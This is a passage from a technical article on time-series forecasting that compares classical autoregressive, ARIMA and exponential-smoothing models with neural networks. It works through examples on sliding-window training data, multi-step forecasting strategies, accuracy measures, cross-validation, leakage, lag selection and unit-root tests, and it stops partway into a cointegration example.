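# Neural Networks and Autoregressive Models in Time-Series Forecasting: Accuracy Gains and the Loss of Classical Tools for Correlation

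## Autoregressive models, neural networks and forecast accuracy

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, usually at equal intervals. Examples are a country's monthly price index, a shop's daily sales and the hourly load on a power grid. Time-series forecasting means predicting later values from earlier ones, sometimes using other information such as the calendar or planned prices. The field developed among statisticians and econometricians, whose classical models are explicit formulas for how each value depends on earlier ones.

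Neural networks, the flexible fitted functions behind image recognition and language models, are another way to forecast a time series. A forecaster cuts the series into examples, each pairing a stretch of past values with the value that came next, and trains the network to predict the next value from the past ones. This is now ordinary practice. *Forecasting principles and practice the pythonic way* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2025) announced a Python edition of a standard textbook with two new chapters, one of them on neural networks.

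### Lags, autocorrelation and white noise

A lag is an earlier value of a series used to predict a later one. Lag 3 is the value three steps back, and in a monthly series lag 12 is the value from the same month a year earlier. Autocorrelation at lag k is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the values of a series and the values k steps before them. *Univariate 1 Classical Decomposition*, a set of UNC course notes, gives a correlation of 0.22 between neighbouring values in one example series, which is fairly weak.

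White noise is a sequence with no correlation over time, so no weighted sum of its past values helps predict its future ones. It matters mainly because a good model's residuals (the differences between observed values and the model's one-step predictions) should be white noise. If the residuals still correlate with each other, the model has failed to capture something predictable.

A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives the strict definition, which requires any stretch of consecutive values to have the same joint distribution wherever in the series the stretch begins. Trends, yearly seasonal patterns and sudden jumps in level violate this condition, so many business and economic series are not stationary as recorded.

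### The classical models

An autoregressive (AR) model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values. With p lags it is an AR(p) model:

$$y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i\, y_{t-i} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the value at time t, c is a constant, $\phi_i$ is the weight on lag i, p is the number of lags, and $e_t$ is white noise, the part of each new value that the lags do not determine. Once forecasters have chosen p, they can fit the model by linear regression of the series on its own lags.

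An AR(1) model with weight 0.7 and a long-run mean of 100 has a constant of 30, because 30 + 0.7 × 100 = 100. Suppose the last observed value is 110. The best guess for the noise is zero, so the one-step forecast is 30 + 0.7 × 110 = 107. The two-step forecast uses 107 in place of the missing observation, which gives 30 + 0.7 × 107 = 104.9. The third step gives 103.43. Each forecast keeps 70% of the previous distance from the mean, so the distance shrinks from 10 to 7, 4.9 and 3.43, and continues towards zero.

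The same coefficient of 0.7 determines the autocorrelation of the series at every lag, which is 0.7 at one step, 0.49 at two and 0.343 at three. Together with the noise level, it also determines how uncertain each forecast is. If the model is right, these two estimated numbers and the mean fully describe how the series behaves over time.

The series is stationary only if the weight lies between −1 and 1. At 0, the series is white noise around its mean. At 1, with no constant, it is a random walk, in which each value is the last value plus noise and there is no mean to return to.

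A moving-average term uses past errors instead of past values. In $y_t = c + e_t + \theta e_{t-1}$ with $\theta = 0.5$, a shock of +4 today raises tomorrow's value by 2 and has no effect after that. The same shock in the AR(1) example would raise the following values by 2.8, 1.96, 1.37 and so on, with the effect shrinking but never reaching zero. A forecaster can't observe the errors directly and has to reconstruct them by running the model through the series from its start, which makes moving-average terms similar to recurrent networks.

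ARIMA puts these pieces together. The letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average, and the "integrated" part refers to differencing, which replaces the series with its step-to-step changes. An ARIMA(p, d, q) model differences the series d times and then fits p autoregressive and q moving-average terms to the result $z_t$:

$$z_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i z_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \theta_j e_{t-j} + e_t$$

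Undoing the differencing turns forecasts of changes back into forecasts of levels. A random walk is ARIMA(0, 1, 0), so differencing it once leaves only white noise.

Simple exponential smoothing starts from a different idea. Keep a running forecast, and after each new observation move it a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what happened:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1 - \alpha)\hat y_t$$

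Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* gives an example with $\alpha = 0.3$, a forecast of 128 and an outcome of 133. The forecast was 5 too low, so the next one rises by 1.5 to 129.5. Expanding the formula shows that each forecast is a weighted average of all past observations, with weights that shrink geometrically with age. In the textbook chapter *Simple exponential smoothing*, the three latest observations get weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128 when $\alpha$ is 0.2, and 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032 when $\alpha$ is 0.8. Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecast for every future step, and extended versions add a trend and a season. It also belongs to the ARIMA family, since its forecasts match those of an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) model without a constant.

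Among the remaining classical methods, the naive forecast repeats the last observed value. Seasonal naive repeats the last observed seasonal cycle, so next July's forecast is last July's figure. Theta, in its standard form, splits a seasonally adjusted series into a straight trend line and a copy whose departures from that line are twice as large. It then extrapolates the copy by simple exponential smoothing and averages the result with the extended trend line. A combination averages the forecasts of several methods.

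Exponential smoothing and similar simple methods are still useful. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field by some eighty specialists, describes them as robust and less prone to overfitting than complex methods. Combinations of methods do better still. The 2018 M4 competition scored methods on 100,000 series, and 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods, as its organisers report in *The M4 Competition*.

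### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

A feed-forward network takes a fixed window of past values as its input. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of those values and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Further layers may do the same with the previous layer's outputs, and a final weighted sum produces the forecast. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average error on the training examples. Without the nonlinear functions, the network would be an AR model. These functions let it represent, for example, a series that falls back quickly from high values and recovers slowly from low ones, but they also come with more parameters to estimate. An AR(12) model has 13 parameters, counting the constant, while a network with the same 12 lags and a single layer of 8 units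 has 113.

A recurrent network reads the series one value at a time. At each step it combines the new value with the hidden state, a set of numbers carried over from the previous step, to produce an updated state, always with the same weights. The forecast comes from the latest state. A recurrent network therefore has no fixed list of lags, and in principle a value from far back can still affect the forecast. In practice, simple recurrent networks lose distant information, as Nikpour notes in the practitioner's guide *From ARIMA to Transformers*. Two more elaborate designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add learned switches that control what the state keeps and drops.

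### Testing on later data, against a naive rule

Small residuals on the training data are weak evidence of a good model, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce that data almost exactly, including random variation that will not recur. The standard remedy is to fit the model on the earlier part of the series and score its forecasts on the rest. The split follows time order because, in practice, forecasters cannot train on future data.

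A single held-back period may be unusual, such as a Christmas season, so a more careful test, called rolling-origin evaluation, moves the starting point forward and forecasts again. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source forecasting tools, does this with retail sales data, using three separate 28-day test periods and refitting every model before each one.

Information from the test period can still leak into training in less obvious ways. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of smoothing or normalising the whole series before splitting it, which lets later values alter earlier ones.

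A low error on held-out data means little on its own, because some series are easy to forecast, so models are also compared with a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. On a random walk, the naive forecast is the best possible in theory, and any model that beats it in a test has done so by luck. A naive forecast that updates at every step looks excellent on a plot, because its line is the real one shifted by one step, and readers notice the small horizontal gap rather than the vertical one, which is the error. For seasonal data, the fair benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, papers at leading machine-learning conferences have instead compared new methods with non-seasonal models on seasonal series, which makes almost any method look good.

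### Accuracy measures

Raw errors cannot be meaningfully averaged across series with different units or scales, such as millions of dollars and tins of soup. Mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* in 2006, avoids this problem by dividing a method's mean absolute error by the naive forecast's average one-step absolute error on the training data.

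Suppose the training data in the AR(1) example are 104, 106, 105, 108 and 110, and the next three outcomes are 109, 104 and 104. Consecutive training values differ by 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the naive rule's in-sample absolute error averages 2.

| Steps ahead | Outcome | AR(1) forecast | Error | Naive forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 107 | 2 | 110 | 1 |
| 2 | 104 | 104.9 | 0.9 | 110 | 6 |
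| 3 | 104 | 103.43 | 0.57 | 110 | 6 |

The AR(1) errors average 1.16, so its MASE is 1.16 / 2 = 0.58. The naive forecast averages 4.33, for a MASE of 2.17.

A forecast with a MASE above 1, often read as "worse than naive", can still beat the naive forecast, which itself scores 2.17 here. The denominator measures one-step errors, while the test forecasts three steps ahead, which is harder. The denominator also varies. For monthly series it is usually the average change from the same month a year earlier, as in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), and *The Nixtlaverse* recomputes a seasonal denominator at each of its three starting points. MASE figures from two studies are comparable only if the series, horizon and denominator all match.

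Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average size of outcome and forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{200\,|y_t - \hat y_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat y_t|}$$

In the table, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is 1.1% for the AR(1) model and 4.0% for the naive forecast. Despite its name, sMAPE treats high and low forecasts differently. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%, so a method can improve its score slightly by forecasting high. The measure is also unreliable when values are near zero.

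The M4 organisers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. OWA is the average of two ratios, a method's sMAPE and MASE over the whole competition, each divided by the same measure for a baseline called Naive 2. Naive 2 is the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment where the series needs one. A score of 1 equals the baseline, and 0.9 means errors are roughly 10% smaller. If the competition consisted of only the three forecasts in the table, the AR(1) model would have an OWA of 0.27, far below what any method achieves on real data.

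All these measures grade a single number per step. Many users need a range, and for that a model produces quantiles: a 90% quantile of 110 is a claim that the outcome will fall below 110 nine times in ten. Pinball loss grades such claims. For quantile level q and forecast $\hat y$ it is

$$L_q(y, \hat y) = \max\big(q(y - \hat y),\ (q-1)(y - \hat y)\big)$$

With q = 0.9 and a forecast of 110, the quantile loss is 4.5 if the outcome is 115 and 0.5 if it is 105. Because of this asymmetry, forecasting the true 90% quantile minimizes the expected loss. At q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. Averaging the loss over several quantile levels measures the accuracy of a whole predicted distribution.

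### Two questions about replacing the model

How much accuracy do networks add? A review by Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, contains evidence that points both ways. They tabulated results from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, using a score based on pinball loss on which seasonal naive equals 1 and lower is better. Automatically selected ARIMA models scored 0.912. N-BEATS, a feed-forward network trained on the benchmark's own data, scored 0.816, and Chronos-2, a large network that Amazon trained beforehand on many other series, scored 0.485. (The benchmark's rules substitute seasonal naive results when a statistical model runs over its time limit, so the ARIMA figure may be somewhat too harsh.)

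Chen and Wang then ran a small test of their own on three monthly US series: inflation, industrial production and the federal funds rate. A linear regression on lagged values, with a penalty to keep its weights small, had errors averaging 0.795 times the naive forecast's. Two transformers, networks that weight past values according to the input itself, averaged 0.926 and 0.987. Both had under 3,000 parameters and used no outside data. The gains from neural networks seem to depend heavily on how much data they are trained on and which classical model they are compared with.

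Forecasters also give up tools when a learned function replaces the model of correlation. According to O'Reilly's *Statistical Models for Time Series*, classical time-series models account for correlations between points in one series, whereas standard regression methods treat every data point as independent. Training a network on windows treats correlated data as independent examples. The network may forecast 107 after 110, as the AR(1) model does, but none of its weights corresponds to the model's coefficient of 0.7. Without that coefficient, forecasters lose the autocorrelations it implies, the path of a shock through later values, the formula for forecast uncertainty, and the standard test of whether a lag matters.

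Chen and Wang conclude that the established tools for testing and structural analysis "do not carry over directly" to many modern forecasting models, though they add that nonlinear models can support versions of these tools under extra assumptions. Losing the tools may not matter to someone who only wants a forecast of tomorrow's sales, but it probably will to someone who needs a reliable interval around next quarter's total.

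## Turning a time series into training examples

A regression method needs rows that pair inputs with a known target, but a time series is a single column of numbers. The supervised framing builds these rows by using past values as inputs and later values as targets.

### The sliding window

First choose a window length, say two values. Place the window at the start of the series, write down the values inside it as inputs and the value just after it as the target, then move the window one step along and do the same again until the series runs out. The series 10, 12, 11, 14, 13, 15 gives four rows:

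| Row | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 15 |

Six values give only four rows because the first two have no full window before them. The value 14 appears as the target of row 2, as lag 1 in row 3 and as lag 2 in row 4. This overlap causes most of the problems with the framing.

Any regression method can now use the rows. Ordinary least squares gives

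$$\hat y_{t+1} = 2.10 + 0.006\, y_t + 0.943\, y_{t-1}$$

and a forecast of 14.44 for the next value. This is an AR(2) model, fitted the usual way. (Maximum likelihood would also use the first two values as data and give slightly different numbers.) Four rows are far too few for three parameters, and the odd weights mostly reflect the zigzag in this short series. But the arithmetic would be the same with 4,000 rows, so slicing a series into windows changes nothing by itself.

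Things change when the forecaster replaces the weighted sum with a nonlinear function, such as a network, or treats the rows as independent draws. The documentation of sktime, an open-source Python library for time series, warns about treating rows as independent, because their order carries information.

### Recursive, direct and multi-output forecasts

The four rows above train a model to forecast one step ahead, but most users need longer-range forecasts. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, describe the main ways to produce them.

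Recursive forecasting keeps the one-step model and feeds its forecasts back in as if they were observations. With two lags and a last observation at time T:

$$\hat y_{T+1} = f(y_T, y_{T-1}), \quad \hat y_{T+2} = f(\hat y_{T+1}, y_T), \quad \hat y_{T+3} = f(\hat y_{T+2}, \hat y_{T+1})$$

On the small series this gives 14.44, 16.32 and 15.81. From the third step on, the inputs contain no observed values at all.

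Direct forecasting fits a separate function for each horizon h, always from observed values, with p the number of lags:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = f_h(y_T, \dots, y_{T-p+1})$$

For two steps ahead, the pair 10, 12 now has the target 14, the pair 12, 11 has 13, and the pair 11, 14 has 15. These three rows determine the three parameters exactly, and the fitted function, $8.8 + 0.6\,y_t - 0.2\,y_{t-1}$, forecasts 15.2, compared with 16.32 from recursion. For three steps ahead, only two rows remain, so least squares has no unique solution.

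Multi-output forecasting fits one function that returns the whole horizon of H steps at once:

$$(\hat y_{T+1}, \dots, \hat y_{T+H}) = F(y_T, \dots, y_{T-p+1})$$

The input pair 10, 12 then has two targets, 11 and 14. If F is linear and fitted by ordinary least squares, this is equivalent to H separate regressions on the same rows. The methods differ only when something links the outputs, such as hidden units that feed all of them. Multi-output forecasting is now the usual choice for deep networks. All nine architectures in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) produce the full horizon in a single pass.

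### Accumulated error against fewer, noisier examples

The standard complaint about recursion is that early mistakes contaminate later forecasts. *LeapTS* (2026), which proposes a new forecasting method, gives the worst case as a formula. If the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$, and the true one-step function can stretch a difference in its input by a factor of up to $\lambda$, then the error after P steps is at most

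$$\epsilon\,\frac{\lambda^P - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

With $\lambda = 1.1$ and 24 steps, the formula gives 88 times the one-step error $\epsilon$. But it assumes $\lambda > 1$. For an AR(1) process with weight 0.7, each step shrinks inherited errors by 30%, and the same sum never exceeds about 3.3 times $\epsilon$.

Some recent papers omit this condition. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) describes a small bias in an AR(1) coefficient as leading to exponential divergence over a 365-day horizon. The forecast does diverge if the bias pushes the coefficient past 1, since 1.01 to the power of 365 is about 38. But if the true coefficient is 0.7, the estimate is 0.75, and the series starts 10 above its mean, the forecast is off by 0.5 at the first step, 0.73 at the second and 0.79 at the third, and then the error shrinks towards zero.

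Recursion has a subtler fault when the function is curved. Suppose each value is the square of the previous one divided by 10, plus noise, and the one-step forecast is 10. If the noise is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the next value will be 8 or 12. The value after that will average 6.4 in the first case and 14.4 in the second, so the right two-step forecast is their mean, 10.4. Recursion puts 10 into the function and forecasts 10. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, derive the general size of this gap, about half the noise variance times the second derivative of the function. The gap remains even with unlimited data and a perfect one-step model. It is zero for a linear model, because the second derivative is zero.

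Direct forecasting avoids both problems, but each extra step of horizon removes one row of training data. The targets are also noisier, since a two-step target contains two random shocks. Ben Taieb and Bontempi's group point out that because the model for each horizon is fitted independently, the forecasts can turn a smooth trend into a broken curve.

Ben Taieb and Atiya measure the shortage as residuals per parameter, the number of training errors divided by the number of weights. With a series of 100 values, the network from earlier (12 lags, 8 hidden units, 113 parameters) has 88 rows for one-step forecasts, or 0.78 residuals per parameter. A direct model for step 12 has 77 rows, or 0.68 residuals per parameter. A multi-output network for all 12 steps has 212 parameters and 924 residuals, or 4.4 per parameter. This last figure overstates how much data there is, because the 924 residuals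 come from only 88 distinct observations, but sharing hidden units across horizons does reduce the number of weights.

For linear models, choosing between direct and iterated forecasting is often a choice of fitting criterion. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that with two lags and two steps, iterating some one-step model can reproduce any direct model. Finding that one-step model means solving a cubic equation, which always has a real root. In the small series, iterating one-step weights of about 0.906 and −0.221 would give the direct weights of 0.6 and −0.2, but least squares on one-step errors picked other weights. A US Census Bureau paper, *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?*, likewise attributes the differences in performance mainly to the fitting method and to how the model is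 misspecified.

Green and colleagues state the equivalence for linear predictors in general, but it fails for models with a single lag. Applying such a model twice squares its weight, so recursion can never produce the negative two-step weight that a direct model can have.

Ben Taieb, Bontempi and their co-authors tested all the strategies on the 111 series of the NN5 competition. Each series covers about two years of daily withdrawals from a British cash machine, and the task is to forecast the next 56 days. The researchers changed only the strategy and used the same learning method throughout, which finds similar past windows and averages what followed them.

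| Preparation of the data | Direct | Recursive | Multi-output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Seasonal adjustment and selected lags | 20.1% | 19.1% | 18.9% |

*sMAPE over the test period, averaging over neighbourhood sizes; lower is better.*

Multi-output was best throughout, and recursive beat direct in nearly every configuration. In the second row of the table, though, the difference between recursive and multi-output was not statistically significant. The comparison covers only one dataset and one learning method, and the earlier studies the paper reviews contradict each other.

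Ben Taieb and Atiya's later simulations partly explain this. Direct forecasting generally had the smallest bias and did best on longer series, while multi-output forecasting had the smallest variance. Overall, they recommended a compromise in which each model forecasts a block of several steps. In economics, *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* reaches a similar conclusion for linear models. It finds, from theory and simulation, that recursive forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error dominates, and that direct forecasts may do better if the model misspecifies the dynamics.

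Recent results don't settle whether networks should forecast recursively or directly. Green and colleagues trained tiny networks, with 50 lags and two hidden units, to forecast two steps ahead on a standard benchmark of electricity-transformer readings. Over 50 random starts, the recursive version had lower error on average than the direct one but varied more from run to run. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) reports that a direct version of its model did worse than recursive simulation at every horizon. The paper also proves that, for models like this one that predict a full probability distribution, the error in the distribution grows at most like the square root of the horizon. Simulating whole paths also lets a user forecast a four-week total, which separate forecasts for each week do not allow without further assumptions.

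On the other side, *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) measured how errors grow for six neural forecasters on sixteen datasets. The error at step 336 was 14 times the first-step error when the networks predicted step-to-step changes and summed them, and 5 times when they predicted levels. Because each ratio is relative to that method's own first-step error, the ratios do not show which method was more accurate at step 336. A random walk's errors grew at almost the same rate as those of the summed changes, so much of that growth may be unavoidable on series that really do wander.

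### What dependent rows are worth

Treating rows as independent can still produce a good fit. Shuffling them while training a feed-forward network is harmless because the sum of squared errors is the same in any order. In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Time Series*, Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas (2021) study a family of forecasting rules that includes those of standard moving-average and volatility models. They prove that, for a stationary series, minimising average error on one dependent series approaches the best accuracy available in the family as the series gets longer. This holds even if no rule in the family matches the process that generated the data. However, the family does not include neural networks, and the series may need to be very long.

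Dependence reduces how much a forecaster can learn from the data. If today's value largely determines tomorrow's, observing tomorrow's adds little information. In an AR(1) series with weight 0.7, 100 observations estimate the mean about as precisely as 18 independent ones.

For independent rows, standard results in learning theory guarantee that, with high probability, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most an amount that grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with the number of rows. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2016), in *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, extend these results to dependent data by cutting the series into blocks and using every second one, so that a full block separates any two they use. If dependence has nearly died out over that distance, the blocks behave almost like independent draws. The strength of the guarantee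 then depends on the number of blocks rather than the number of observations, with a small correction for the remaining dependence.

The effective sample can be much smaller than the number of observations. McDonald and his co-authors started with 12,541 daily returns on IBM shares, dropped 688 days on which the price did not move, and had an effective sample of 538. For a model of the share's volatility, the training error was 1.44 and the upper bound on future error, at 95% confidence, was 15.92. Predicting the mean had a slightly higher training error, 1.51, but a lower bound, 12.63, so a forecaster choosing by the bound would pick the mean. With 245 quarters of US macroeconomic data, the effective sample was about 25 and the bound was about fifty times the training error.

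These upper bounds are too loose to estimate accuracy. They also hold only if the series is stationary and its dependence fades with time, and according to the paper, nobody can verify the fading from data. In practice, forecasters estimate future error on held-out data.

### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

K-fold cross-validation is the usual way to do that with independent data. It splits the rows at random into K groups, fits the model on all but one group, scores it on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. This uses every row for testing, which helps when data are scarce. On a time series, however, the training rows come from both before and after the test rows. As Hewamalage and colleagues note, this turns forecasting into filling in missing values, and some models cannot work with gaps in the series.

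Even so, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, showed that ordinary K-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are lags, if the errors are uncorrelated. The target in a held-out row is a function of its lags plus a new shock. The model already receives the lags, so the training rows could leak only the shock, and if shocks are uncorrelated, those in other rows carry no linear information about it. Forecasters can check this condition by testing whether the residuals are white noise. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on a statistics package, concludes that too many lags are safer here than too few, because a model with extra lags still has uncorrelated errors.

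Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that this is not quite enough. If row 2 of the small series, whose target is 14, is held out, rows 3 and 4 stay in the training set, and both contain 14 as an input. The fitted weights therefore depend on the shock that was supposed to be held out. The bias disappears as the series grows, but in a short series it can differ between candidate models and change which one is selected. Lusompa's argument is purely algebraic and does not show how large the bias usually is.

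K-fold fails more badly when the condition itself does not hold. A model with too few lags leaves correlation in its errors, and K-fold then underestimates the true error. Direct forecasts two or more steps ahead also have correlated errors, even when the model is correct, because neighbouring targets share shocks. One remedy is to leave a gap between the training and test data. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that tests one observation at a time and drops a few observations on either side of it from the training data. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) instead keeps the ordinary folds and corrects the error estimate for the correlation.

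A gap doesn't help if the series is changing. A forecaster predicting next year has only past data, while a K-fold model has data from both sides of every test point and can interpolate across a shift in level. A changing series therefore needs a rolling-origin split, which is also the safer default when the residuals are correlated or the model needs an unbroken series. Petropoulos and colleagues describe two forms. With ten years of data, an expanding window trains on years 1 to 7 and tests on year 8, then trains on years 1 to 8 and tests on year 9. A sliding window drops year 1 when it adds year 8, which makes sense if old data have become misleading. Both forms test on fewer observations than K-fold and require refitting the model at each origin.

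### How the future leaks into training

Shuffling rows before the split is the most common cause of leakage, and general-purpose machine-learning tools do it by default. The leakage is worst for multi-step targets. In an hourly series with a 24-hour horizon, two rows that start an hour apart share 23 of their 24 target values, so after a random split nearly every test row has a near-copy in the training set. A flexible network can then score well by memorising.

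A split by date can also leak if the forecaster assigns rows to training or test by the date of their inputs. Suppose the training period of the small series ends at the fourth value, 14. The inputs 11 and 14 fall within the training period, but their target, 13, falls after it ends. Every target in a training row must fall before the forecast starts, so a longer horizon removes more rows.

Scaling can also leak information from the test set, and this is easier to miss. Networks train better on values near zero, so forecasters usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation first. If the last two values of the small series, 13 and 15, are the test set, the training mean is 11.75 and the mean of the whole series is 12.5. Ordinary least squares gives the same forecasts whichever data is used for scaling, but a model with a penalty on its weights and constant may not. In the extreme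 case, the penalty is so heavy that the model always outputs zero in scaled units, so it always forecasts the mean used for scaling. Scaled on the training data, it forecasts 11.75 and has an average error of 2.25. Scaled on the whole series, it forecasts 12.5 and has an average error of 1.5. The error falls by a third only because the series was rising and the second mean includes the higher test values.

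Choosing the window length, or any other setting, by its score on the test period is also a leak. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues avoided this by splitting each 735-day series into 623 days for fitting, the next 56 for choosing settings and the last 56 for testing. Pretrained networks carry a further risk, because the test series may have been in their pretraining data.

The sktime documentation describes another error, using code modelled on the M4 competition's. A forecaster who wants to predict the next 36 months builds test rows with the same sliding window as before and gets 36 predictions. Each row contains the actual values up to the month before its target, so these are 36 one-step forecasts rather than one 36-month forecast. The score is correct for someone who makes a new forecast every month, but on a random walk the average error over a true 36-step forecast is about four times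 the one-step error.

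## Choosing lags and removing trend and seasonality

Before fitting any model, a forecaster must decide how many lags to use and what to do about trend and seasonality. Forecasters using classical methods make these decisions from plots and tests of the series. People who train networks mostly try several options and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

### The Box–Jenkins procedure

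George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the classical procedure in a 1970 textbook. Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models* breaks it into four steps. The forecaster differences the series until it is stationary, uses its autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations to choose the lags, fits the model, and checks the residuals. A pattern left in the residuals suggests that the model needs another term.

The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between values k steps apart after allowing for the values in between. It equals the weight on lag k in an AR(k) model. In the AR(1) example with weight 0.7, the correlation of 0.49 at lag 2 comes entirely through the value in the middle (0.7 × 0.7), so the partial autocorrelation there is zero. In the moving-average example with $\theta = 0.5$, the correlation at lag 2 is zero but the partial autocorrelation is not.

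| Lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), autocorrelation | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 | 0.240 |
| AR(1), partial autocorrelation | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving average, autocorrelation | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving average, partial autocorrelation | 0.4 | −0.19 | 0.09 | −0.05 |

The same contrast holds at higher orders, and MathWorks' *Select ARIMA Model for Time Series Using Box-Jenkins Methodology* uses it as the rule for reading the plots. It recommends fitting an AR model with *p* lags if the partial autocorrelations stop abruptly after lag *p*, using moving-average terms if the autocorrelations stop abruptly, and considering a mixture if both fade gradually.

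An estimated partial autocorrelation is almost never exactly zero, even when the true value is. If the true value is zero, an estimate from n observations falls within about $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$ in 95% of samples, or about ±0.2 for 100 observations. Forecasters draw this band on the plot and usually ignore estimates inside it. With 100 observations from the AR(1) series, the estimate at lag 1 should be far outside the band and the others mostly inside, though on a plot of 24 lags about one will fall outside by chance.

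The plots often leave several candidates. Brockwell and Davis (1991), in *Model Building and Forecasting with ARIMA Processes*, treat them as guidance and make AICc, the corrected Akaike information criterion, their main test. With L the maximised likelihood, k the number of estimated parameters (counting the noise variance) and T the number of observations:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\ln L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}$$

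The forecaster picks the model with the lowest value. With 100 observations, the penalty is 6.25 for an AR(1) model with a constant and 8.42 for an AR(2), so the second lag is worth including only if it cuts the residual variance by at least about 2%. An AR(12) has a penalty of 32.9 and would have to cut the variance by about 23% relative to the AR(1).

### Unit-root tests

Forecasters cannot use AICc to choose the number of differences, because differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood. They use unit-root tests instead. A series has a unit root if shocks permanently affect its level, as in a random walk.

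The Dickey–Fuller test regresses each change in the series on the previous level. In the AR(1) example, the weight on the level is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which is negative because high values tend to come down. For a random walk, the weight is zero. The test divides the estimated weight by its standard error and rejects a unit root if the ratio is below about −2.9. This cutoff is lower than the usual one-sided cutoff of about −1.65 because the ratio has an unusual distribution when there is a unit root. The common augmented version, ADF, adds past changes to the regression to absorb remaining correlation. KPSS, another common test, starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is stationary, and checks for evidence against it.

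With 100 observations and a true weight of 0.7, the ratio is typically around −4.2, so the test usually rejects a unit root, correctly. At 0.95 the ratio is around −1.6, so the test usually fails to reject a unit root even though the series is stationary. This mistake has little effect on a one-step forecast but a large effect on distant ones. If a series is now 10 above its mean, the forecast for twenty steps ahead is 3.6 above the mean with a weight of 0.95, but still 10 above it with a random walk.

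The tests can also give conflicting results. In *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework* (2025), a study of Nordic electricity prices, ADF rejected a unit root and KPSS rejected stationarity on the same data. A third test indicated that most of the series had a unit root at the weekly lag, meaning that shocks to the weekly pattern were permanent. After weekly differencing, ADF and KPSS both indicated that the series were stationary.

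### Spurious regression and cointegration

Trends can make unrelated series look related. The series 10, 12, 13, 15, 18 and the series 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 have a correlation of 0.98. Their step-to-step changes (2, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 1, 2) have a correlation of exactly zero.

In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one on the other. The standard significance test indicated a relationship about three times in four, although none existed. The test assumes independent residuals, but these wander almost as much as the series themselves, so the 50 observations carry only about as much information as a handful of independent ones. Longer series make the problem worse because the test statistic tends to grow with their length.

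Regressing a series on its own lags mostly avoids spurious relationships, because each value of a random walk starts from the previous one. The risk comes from adding other trending series as inputs, and a network is no safer than a linear regression. Testing on later, held-out data gives some protection, because a spurious relationship usually breaks down there. But two unrelated series can pass the test if both rise through the training and test periods.

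Differencing both series removes most spurious relationships, but it can also remove a real one. Two series are cointegrated if each has a unit root but some weighted combination of them is stationary. Gas prices at two connected trading hubs might behave this way, since traders buy at the cheaper hub and sell at the dearer one. Suppose the price at hub A is a random walk and the gap between B and A shrinks by 30% a day:

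$$\Delta B_t = \Delta A_t - 0.3\,(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}) + e_t$$

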